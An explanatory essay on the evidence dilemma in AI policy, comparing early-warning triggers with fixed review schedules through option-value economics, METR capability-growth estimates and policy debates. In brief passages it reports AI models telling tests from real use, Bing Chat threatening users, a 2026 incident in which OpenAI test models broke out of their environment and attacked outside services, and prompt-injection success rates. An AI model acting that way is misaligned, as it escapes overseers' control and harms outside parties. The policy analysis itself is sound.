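# The Evidence Dilemma in AI Policy: Early Warnings, Triggers and Fixed Reviews

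## What the evidence dilemma is

The evidence dilemma in AI policy is that policymakers often have to decide what to do about a risk before they have good evidence of how serious it is. If they act early, they may pass rules that turn out to be useless or even harmful, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late.

Much of the phrase's use can be traced to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose two editions describe the dilemma differently. In the first, Bengio (2025) attributed it to the "pace and unpredictability" of advances in general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. Early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to limit the harm at all if capabilities advanced suddenly. In the second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept both sides of the dilemma but put more weight on the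 risks of acting early. They wrote that early action could be "even harmful" and warned of "entrenching ineffective interventions", which means that bad rules might be hard to remove. They described the risk of waiting more mildly, calling society "vulnerable", and the summary no longer mentions that limiting harm could become impossible. They also attributed the dilemma mainly to evidence about AI being slow to emerge and hard to assess, rather than to sudden advances in AI. This explanation is a little more hopeful, since governments can do something about slow evidence.

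Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first edition and over a hundred to the second, and shorter updates have appeared between editions. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN helped to nominate an advisory panel. AI companies comment on drafts, but the independent writers control the text and make no policy recommendations. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that AI is advancing much faster than ways to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

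Others have adopted the phrase, but some keep only one side of the dilemma. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quoted the 2025 wording at length and used it to argue for rules that produce evidence, such as company disclosure and the reporting of harms. The summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) mentions only the danger of acting too late. UN News (2026) added that by the time enough evidence exists, the technology "may already have moved on", so the evidence would be out of date as well as late. If waiting is the only danger, there is hardly a dilemma, just a reason to hurry, and Secretary-General António Guterres did urge leaders to act "without delay" when the United Nations (2026) released the panel's report. The two-sided version is more useful because acting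 quickly also carries risks.

### Why the evidence comes late

Before releasing a model, developers run capability evaluations, which test what it can do, including dangerous things. The results poorly predict how models behave in real use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They describe a study in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models, so the scores alone would not have revealed the problem. Some models can also tell a test from real use, which makes the results even less reliable.

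Developers also know things that outsiders don't, such as what data a model was trained on. Training data shapes what a model can do, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Knowing what a model was trained on would therefore help a regulator assess its dangers. Companies usually limit what they disclose. They have legitimate reasons, including security and intellectual property, but secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed material. Outsiders can't simply build a copy to study, because a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Its maker, a frontier developer, may also have a stronger model in-house than any it sells.

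Another difficulty is that the best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some rules, for example, set a developer's duties according to how much computation went into training its model. Developers have since improved performance by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. A count of training computation leaves this out, so a rule already in force can be using the wrong measure.

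Even with better evidence, two problems that Bengio and colleagues point out would remain. Competition pushes companies to release AI systems quickly, and much of the harm falls on people who neither make nor buy them.

Demanding more evidence can be a way of stalling. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Hadfield-Menell (2025) recalls that talk of "evidence-based policy" served to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. Bommasani and colleagues use the same two industries as warnings, but are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency. This history is a reason to ask who gains from waiting, but it doesn't show that any particular request for evidence is insincere.

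### The older problem: Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a similar dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. The article's title links the idea to the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law.

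Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted what leaded petrol and exhaust fumes would do. By the time the damage was obvious, other technologies had developed around the car, and changing it meant changing them too.

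His answer was to give up on prediction and favour decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe some of his other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open, and complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his argument. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much to buy requires predicting how bad the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Croy thinks most technologies lie somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car was new in 1990, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. This seems right, and it matters for early warnings because they need only partial foresight, in the form of a measurement that tends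 to change before the harm occurs.

Control has also worked better since 1980 than the theory predicted. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes several cases in which control caught up with the technology. Rich democracies put millions of polluting cars on the road and then cut their emissions. In nuclear power and civil aviation, where accidents are rare and hard to predict, engineers and regulators built layers of precaution into the equipment and the routines. But the article counts catching up as success only if nature suffers no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. It also lists artificial intelligence among the harder cases, because the term includes so many different things that a rule aimed at it can easily cover too much or too little.

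AI strains that condition, first because it spreads and improves so quickly. The World Wide Web took about 15 years to bring the internet to a billion users, while ChatGPT had 100 million users in two months. The United Nations panel estimates that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. A technology that spreads this fast also soon becomes hard to change. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, or grew roughly three- to eightfold a year.

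The other addition is unpredictability. Collingridge pictured a technology that people come to understand as it matures, but each new AI model can bring back some of the early ignorance. Bengio gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. He also notes that while the evidence is incomplete, decision-makers can't be sure whether a risk has already arrived. For example, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, after the writing period for his own report ended on 5 December 2024 and before the report was published in January. The results included a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. He had to add a note at the front of the report, in which he said there was as yet no evidence about the model's real-world effects.

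Some models become hard to change on the day they are released, rather than gradually. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can download them, and nobody can recall the copies.

### From warning to response

In the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that companies and governments were developing early warning systems that "may reduce this dilemma". With these systems, policymakers decide in advance what they would do and which observable signals would trigger it.

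Towns that flood have long worked this way. Suppose a town has a gauge some distance upstream and a written flood plan:

| Term | Meaning | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The level of risk a decision-maker is prepared to accept, after safeguards, for the benefits expected | Residents accept about one serious flood a century as the price of living by the river |
| Early-warning indicator | A quantity that people track because it tends to change before the harm it warns of | The water level at the gauge |
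| Threshold | A value of an indicator, or a described capability, that has a meaning fixed in advance | The four-metre mark |
| Trigger | A rule that says what must happen when the indicator reaches a threshold or an event occurs | "At four metres, the duty officer closes the floodgates" |
| Mitigation | A measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe | The closed floodgates |
| Reassessment | A fresh look at the risk, the safeguards or the risk tolerance itself | After three such readings in one winter, the council asks whether the walls are still high enough |
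| Lead time | The time between a warning and the moment at which action would come too late | The six hours in which closing the gates still helps |

The order is indicator, threshold, trigger, and then either mitigation or reassessment. In a flood, closing the gates is mitigation, while a council inquiry afterwards is reassessment and may lead to higher walls or a decision to live with more floods. Risk tolerance determines how high the walls should be and what water level should serve as the threshold. Many organisations never write their risk tolerance down. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies often set theirs implicitly, through their policies and practices.

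Thresholds and triggers are easily confused. Bengio and colleagues define risk thresholds as limits that both separate acceptable from unacceptable risk and set off action. It is better to keep the two ideas separate, because a limit has no effect unless somebody is required to act on it. For example, an AI company can announce what level of capability would be worrying but leave vague what it will do on reaching that level.

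In AI, the indicator is often the result of a capability evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which, according to its documentation, had crossed the company's "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. Google had also defined a more serious level, at which a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, and thought a revised model might reach it within months. The alert threshold is set below the dangerous level to give people time to prepare, just as the town's gauge is placed upstream.

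Developers usually describe such arrangements in a safety framework, a published document explaining how they will assess and manage severe risks from their models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Many of the promises are if-then commitments to have certain mitigations in place if a model has a certain capability. Bengio also describes systems that reverse the burden of proof by requiring a developer to produce evidence of safety before releasing a model, so that missing evidence delays the release rather than the safeguard.

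The main alternative is the fixed review, which takes place on a set schedule, such as once a year, whatever has happened since the last one. In the town, the council would inspect the flood defences every March, even after a dry winter when no reading had come near four metres, and even if the gauge had broken in January without anyone noticing. A March inspection cannot get the gates closed in November, whereas a trigger can, provided that the flood comes from the river the town chose to measure.

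Triggers and fixed reviews can also work together, because thresholds become outdated. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to change a threshold's value over time and, if necessary, replace the measurement behind it. Someone has to check that measurement, and a fixed review date is a fairly reliable way to make sure they do.

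## When to act before the evidence is in

Waiting for better evidence makes sense if the evidence is likely to arrive while policymakers can still use it. Otherwise, waiting amounts to deciding to do nothing. Economists have studied how to tell these situations apart since the 1970s, when most of their examples involved forests and lakes.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when planners should develop wild land if the development can't be undone. Planners who wait may learn how valuable the wild land is and can still develop it later, but once they build, they can't act on what they learn. Leaving the land alone therefore has an extra value beyond what the land itself is worth. Economists call this quasi-option value or, loosely, option value. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the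 same year.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the idea with a forest that its owners can keep or clear for farming. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Clearing it today is worth 200, while waiting to find out and then clearing it is worth 140. Owners who had to make a final choice today would clear the forest, because keeping it is worth only 190 on average. Owners who can wait would keep the forest if it contains valuable information and clear it if it doesn't, which is worth 230 on average. The option value is 30, the difference between waiting and the best immediate choice.

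Option value disappears if the owners will never find out what the forest contains because, as the OECD points out, waiting has no benefit when it cannot reduce ignorance. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that, in a simple choice between developing and not developing, option value can't exceed the value of the information itself. It may also be fairly small. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, option value favoured more conservation, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

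Arrow and Fisher assume that planners learn as time passes, whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". This assumption fits AI badly, because people learn a great deal about a model by building it and letting the public use it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting, but can't scale back down. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because others bear some of the harm or because it collects an outsized share of the gains.

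Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, adjusted as evidence comes in. It is best in that it gives the highest guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows and however much it likes risk. The intuition is that if even a risk-loving company chooses to go slower than the limit, it probably has a good reason, and society benefits too. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy later. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open the hard questions of where to set the limit and who should set it.

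In arguments about AI, "waiting" can mean holding off on development or holding off on regulation, which lets development continue. Arrow and Fisher's planners wait in the first sense, by leaving land undeveloped. Option value is therefore an argument for caution about whichever step is harder to reverse, and people disagree about which one that is.

### Harm and rules can both be permanent

In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) applied the theory to a case where the irreversible mistake is a failure to act, which they called a "sin of omission". In their example, sewage feeds algae in a lake, and the trout decline. The authorities can control the pollution and allow it again if they learn that the lake was never in danger. But if they do nothing and another species takes the trout's place, the trout may never come back, even after the water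 is clean. Acting early keeps more options open, so option value favours regulation. Fisher and Hanemann also suggested studying the algae as a "leading indicator" of what would happen to the fish, which is close to what this field now calls an early-warning indicator.

Early action can also be hard to undo. The money spent on a treatment plant is gone even if the lake didn't need one. The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and warming can't be reversed.

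One risk of acting early on AI is that rules will outlive their purpose. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that regulatory systems are "stickier" than people expect. For example, the US Congress tried to deal with home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, shortly before personal computers made most of the law obsolete. An obsolete law about tape recorders does little damage, but their example of nuclear power is more serious. They argue that excessive regulation made nuclear power too expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more of it would have prevented. If they are right, a bad safety rule can itself do great and lasting harm.

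The lack of a rule can be just as hard to fix later. Bommasani and colleagues recount how engineers designed the early internet for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10% of them. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. By the time the internet became commercial, it was too late to rebuild its foundations.

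Both mistakes can be permanent, so it matters which would happen first. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a rule of thumb from climate economists that waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. AI doesn't fit neatly into either case, because researchers learn fairly quickly what a new model can do but much more slowly how it affects the world once millions of people use it. The rule therefore makes a stronger case for waiting when a danger shows up in tests than when it shows up only in use.

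### An example with numbers

Suppose there is a 15% chance of a harm that would cost $100 billion, and a measure costing $10 billion would prevent it. Doing nothing costs $15 billion on average, so acting now is better than ignoring the problem.

Policymakers could also wait for a warning and act then. Let *q* be the probability that, if the harm is on its way, a warning comes in time. Acting on the warning also costs 10. If no harm is on its way, waiting costs nothing. The average cost of waiting is then:

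0.15 × (10*q* + 100(1 − *q*)) = 15 − 13.5*q*

Waiting costs less than 10 only if *q* is above about 37%. It costs 1.5 with perfect warnings, which makes acting now look wasteful, and 15 with no warnings, the same as ignoring the problem. So whether policymakers should wait for the evidence depends on how good the warning system is.

More generally, if the harm is *H*, its probability *p* and the cost of acting *c*, waiting is better when *q* is above (*pH* − *c*) / (*p*(*H* − *c*)). The required quality of the warning changes a lot with the size and likelihood of the harm, even if acting always costs 10:

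| Chance of the harm | Size of the harm | Average cost of doing nothing | Waiting is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 0% |
| 15% | 100 | 15 | 37% |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 74% |
| 15% | 1,000 | 150 | 94% |

The last row shows why people who fear a catastrophe are so unwilling to wait. If the harm is ten times as large, a warning system that misses one case in ten is no longer good enough. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which a terrible worst case can justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence. Sunstein adds that governments should choose the cheapest methods that reduce the risk.

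A high *q* is hard to achieve because several things have to go right. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting the danger, officials have an 80% chance of believing the result, and they then have an 80% chance of acting in time, *q* is only about 51%.

Governments can improve *q*. When *q* is 30%, policymakers should act now, at a cost of 10. If better monitoring raises *q* to 60%, they should wait instead, at an average cost of 6.9. The monitoring is therefore worth up to 3.1, even though it prevents no harm by itself.

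The example leaves out false alarms, which add to the cost of waiting, and it treats the 15% as known, although forecasts of rare events are very uncertain. It also assumes that late action costs no more than early action. If late action costs 40 instead of 10, waiting is better only if *q* is above 56%.

The example also leaves out a reason to wait. It assumes that early action works, but a rule written before anyone understands the danger may miss it. If the measure prevents only half of the harm, acting now costs 17.5 on average, which is worse than doing nothing. It has to prevent at least two-thirds of the harm to break even. This seems to be a stronger argument for the sceptics than any complaint about speculation, because someone can easily believe in a danger and still doubt that a particular bill would reduce it.

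Extra time also helps only if it is used well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI developer under a rule that caps the monthly risk of catastrophe but delays progress by no more than a year, so that rivals can't catch up. To meet the cap, safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. At Gan's baseline rate, this would take at least 17 months of the company's entire computing power, out of the 30 months that the schedule allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as this, no rule can meet both the cap and the limit on delay. The figures come from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator would have to write the rule before knowing whether it could be met.

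The arithmetic is also a reason to be careful with hindsight. In 2023, prominent people signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, judge that it now "seems premature", since more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and developers had learned a lot by building them. They may be right, and what developers learned does count in favour of having carried on. But a harm with a 15% chance of happening will not happen 85% of the time, so its absence is weak evidence about whether the risk was worth taking.

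### How much evidence to ask for

The argument over evidence became heated in 2024 because of SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed it, writing that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Soon afterwards, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policymakers should hold the risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policy.

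Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors, Stephen Casper and David Krueger, replied that such a standard can prevent the evidence from appearing. Much of that evidence belongs to companies with little reason to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, in case the documents turn up in court. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes had made engineers less attentive to safety warnings.

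Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors separate two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as releasing a certain model. Process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models or report serious incidents. The co-authors accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they counted nine fully in place in the EU and one in the United States. California and New York have since passed transparency laws for frontier developers.

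This distinction is useful, and applying it in the example above means spending a little to raise *q*. But the burden is less trivial than its proponents suggest. Registering a model takes only paperwork, but a thorough outside assessment takes skilled people, time and access to trade secrets. Some critics also fear that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors answer that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer as long as policymakers read the information carefully. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also complain that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the 17's article didn't list. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

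The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani later became a lead writer of the California report, which recommends many of the same disclosure measures. Bommasani and colleagues also reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage, and ExxonMobil's own researchers predicted global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. But Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. The two camps still disagree mostly about how strong a prediction has to be before it justifies an expensive restriction.

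In 2026 some critics asked for a great deal of evidence before acting. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier" and warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* replied to him. Its main objection is that almost any sacrifice looks acceptable once human extinction enters a calculation, although we can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity. The last row of the table has this weakness, because anyone who wants to justify a measure can raise the estimate of harm.

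The commentary holds up the Manhattan Project as a model. In 1942 its scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, and the first test went ahead three years later. This is a good example of discipline, but it supports the other side at least as well, because the people who wanted to set off the bomb showed that it was safe before they tested it. No one has a comparable calculation that would settle the question for AI.

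Two writers in Breakthrough Journal make a more practical criticism. After years of arguing with environmentalists about apocalypse, they advise examining each supposed path to disaster closely, because new risks usually resemble old ones and the remedies tend to be more modest than either side expects. They take AI's potential for catastrophic misuse seriously but see no clear evidence that models in commercial products with reasonable safeguards are dangerously misaligned, meaning that they act against their makers' or users' intentions.

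An incident in July 2026 shows how little a warning may settle. Copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, sees this as evidence that developers already struggle to control new models. The writers in Breakthrough Journal point out that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, set impossible tasks and secured the test environment poorly. Both descriptions can be true. But if an event like this doesn't change minds, the chance that officials believe a warning may be well below 80%.

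The standard of evidence should depend on the measure the evidence is meant to justify. Suppose a measure would prevent a harm of 100 units. If the measure imposes a burden of 1 unit, it is worth taking when the harm has more than a 1% chance of happening, but a burden of 50 units requires more than a 50% chance. It is reasonable to ask for extraordinary evidence before halting AI development, but not before requiring an incident report.

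### Low-regret measures

Low-regret measures are worth having even if the risk proves small. They appeal to people who disagree about the 15% figure, because the case for them hardly depends on it. If monitoring costs 1 and raises *q* from 30% to 60%, it saves 2.1 on average, net of its cost. If the harm was never coming, the most that monitoring wastes is 1.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, offer 23 of them. They wrote for the Institute for Progress after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing better ones. The think tank found good evidence that such automation is advancing, but much less about how far it will speed up AI progress or how dangerous this would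 be. It therefore looked for measures that:

- concern only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely
- don't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse

One of its proposals would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Others would fund technology for checking whether companies and countries keep their agreements, and defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, which would be useful even without AI.

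Winter and Bullock make a similar argument but call for more spending. They want governments to avoid overregulating for now but to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. They think spending on a measure is justified even if it has a 95% chance of being wasted and only a 5% chance of helping. Few finance ministries will find this persuasive. Winter and Bullock's point about timing is strong, though. Recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts once the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

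Some of the 23 measures are easier to regret than the label suggests. The Institute for Progress includes tighter export controls on AI chips, which reduce manufacturers' sales, and more electricity for data centres, which would also help companies automate research sooner. There may be good reasons for both, but someone who thinks the main danger is the speed of AI progress could come to strongly regret supplying the extra electricity.

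A larger limitation is that excluding anything costly if the risk proves small also excludes most of what would stop a serious danger. Better monitoring increases the chance of a warning, and better defences reduce the damage, but after the warning someone still has to take the action that costs 10. The Institute for Progress wants the testing body to draft guidelines with risk thresholds, but it doesn't recommend slowing automated research today. Crossing a threshold would "trigger consideration" of moving researchers and computing power from automated research to safety work and wider use of AI. In the flood plan's terms, this is a reassessment, and automated research would continue while it takes place.

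Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day not be enough, if very powerful AI is imminent and "dire risks to public safety are manifesting". By then there may be too little time to put stronger measures in place. Low-regret measures can make a later decision faster and better informed, but they don't determine when to make it, and a government could keep preparing indefinitely in the belief that this was prudent. To avoid this, it has to agree beforehand on a signal that would force the decision, or at least set a date to consider it.

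## What a fixed review schedule misses, and what it secures

Setting a date is the easier way to force a decision, because a legislature can write "every January" into a law without settling what to measure or what level would be alarming. But AI keeps changing between reviews, and it is possible to estimate by how much.

### How far a capability grows between reviews

Suppose officials review their AI policy at regular intervals of length *T* and then need time *L* to put any changes into force. The policy they adopt after one review stays in force until changes from the next one replace it. By then, the evidence behind it is *T* + *L* old. If the capability they are worried about has a doubling time of *d*, it has doubled (*T* + *L*)/*d* times since they last looked:

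growth factor = 2^((*T* + *L*)/*d*)

The best-known estimates of *d* come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) put the doubling time of this length at about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table uses seven months and, for the recent pace, 105 days, a value between METR's two newer figures.

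| Reviews | Time to act (*L*) | Doubling time (*d*) | Growth before policy catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | None | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Yearly | None | 105 days | 11-fold |
| Quarterly | None | 105 days | 1.8-fold |
| Yearly | 6 months | 105 days | 37-fold |
| Quarterly | 6 months | 105 days | 6-fold |
| Continuous | 6 months | 105 days | 3.3-fold |

These figures describe the last day before a change takes effect, when the policy is most out of date. Halfway between two yearly reviews, with no delay in acting, the growth is 3.3-fold rather than 11-fold. The result also depends heavily on *d*. With METR's two newer estimates of *d*, the 11-fold growth becomes about 7-fold or about 17-fold.

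Quarterly reviews seem to work very well only if officials act on the day of the review, which governments hardly ever do. If officials need six months to act, even continuous review allows 3.3-fold growth before anything changes. If they need a new law that takes two years, growth is about 124-fold with continuous review and more with any other schedule. *L* starts when the reviewers stop collecting evidence, so it also includes the time they spend writing.

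Officials can use the formula in reverse to choose a schedule. If they want policy to catch up before a capability more than quadruples, they have two doublings, or 210 days at the recent pace. If they need six months to act, that leaves about four weeks between reviews. If they need more than 210 days, no schedule is frequent enough, and they would do better to prepare measures in advance than to hold more meetings.

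The doubling time can itself change, and if it halves, the growth factor between reviews is squared. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders can't check much of the basis for the estimate. The estimate also uses a different index, so the 105 days can't simply be halved. Still, an interval that seemed sensible when a legislature chose it may be too long by the time of the first review.

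None of these numbers measures danger. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and that models do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI's performance on real work improving much more slowly than the benchmark trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

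Even a perfect measure of capability would not track risk. A large gain in capability can add little risk, while a small gain near a critical threshold can add a lot. Risk also depends on who can use a model and how good the safeguards are. An 11-fold growth factor shows that officials are working from outdated information, but they still have to find out whether the risk has increased.

### The annual report that could not wait a year

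The *International AI Safety Report* first came out in January 2025. By October, Bengio had concluded that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and he wrote that significant changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks. He and his colleagues therefore published two shorter Key Updates, in October and November 2025, before the second full edition in February 2026.

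The October update covered capabilities and what they meant for risk. In January, "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, were recent and their implications uncertain. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) pointed out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October developers were training all the major general-purpose models this way. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. The length of software task that leading systems could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. That is at least a 6.7-fold increase, close to the 7-fold increase that the formula gives for METR's 131-day estimate.

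However, AI had barely changed overall job and wage figures, and systems still failed more than 60% of the time on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service. An update covering only capabilities would have exaggerated how much the world had changed.

In the November update on safeguards, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported slow progress against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model just after one yearly review could therefore be available in an open-weight model before the next.

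The Key Updates were a sensible response, but they solved only part of the problem. More than eight months passed before the first one, long enough for at least fivefold growth at the recent pace. The updates also shortened only the wait for evidence. A government that reads one promptly may still need a year or two to act on it.

### The case for fixed dates

The same experience also supports fixed reviews. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noticed that abilities that would have startled people a year earlier had become "footnotes in product updates", making it hard to keep a realistic sense of how fast AI was changing. Someone who follows AI every day gets used to each small step, and none may be large enough to set off an alarm. A reviewer who has to compare this January with last January sees the total change.

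Alarms also depend on people to raise them. In the United States, regulators traditionally relied on doctors to report the side effects of new medicines. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, explain why this worked poorly. A doctor had to suspect that the drug was causing the problem, doubt their own choice of treatment and then find time to write a report. After the painkiller Vioxx turned out to have serious side effects, the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, proposed in 2006 that regulators reconsider every new drug after five years on the market, whether or not anyone had complained. They would look at all the available evidence, including how well the drug worked.

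Fixed reviews can catch harms that no indicator tracks. A threshold for cyberattacks would not have alerted anyone to the sudden spread of student cheating. Reviewers with a broad enough remit can ask what has gone wrong since the last review.

A fixed review date is also hard to dispute, whereas a developer can contest whether a test result crossed a threshold or put off running the test. But a date known in advance makes some avoidance easier. A developer that wants as little scrutiny as possible can release its model the day after a review and have the whole of *T* + *L* before policy catches up.

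Predictability also has legitimate uses. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies often prefer a poorly designed rule to one that keeps changing and disrupts their plans. Officials have reasons to value stability too, because a rule that may soon be relaxed is hard to enforce and an agency that often changes its mind looks weak. With a fixed schedule, everyone at least knows when the rules are likely to change. A trigger that could reopen them at any time is less reassuring, particularly to a small company without a legal department.

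### Whether the reviews actually happen

The argument so far assumes that the review takes place. McCray and colleagues checked this assumption against existing US rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. They looked for programmes with what they called planned adaptation, meaning an advance commitment to reconsider a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to collect new evidence for that review.

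McCray and colleagues assembled 32 initiatives and found that only five qualified. Six of the rejected ones were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them. Some agencies had changed rules without learning anything new. The highway safety agency had published a series of studies of its own rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had been changed because of them. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton told agencies to re-examine their existing regulations, with effects that the researchers call "at best, unremarkable".

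The survey was preliminary and relied partly on asking around, so it may have missed some successes. Even so, its results are evidence against the view that promising a review is enough.

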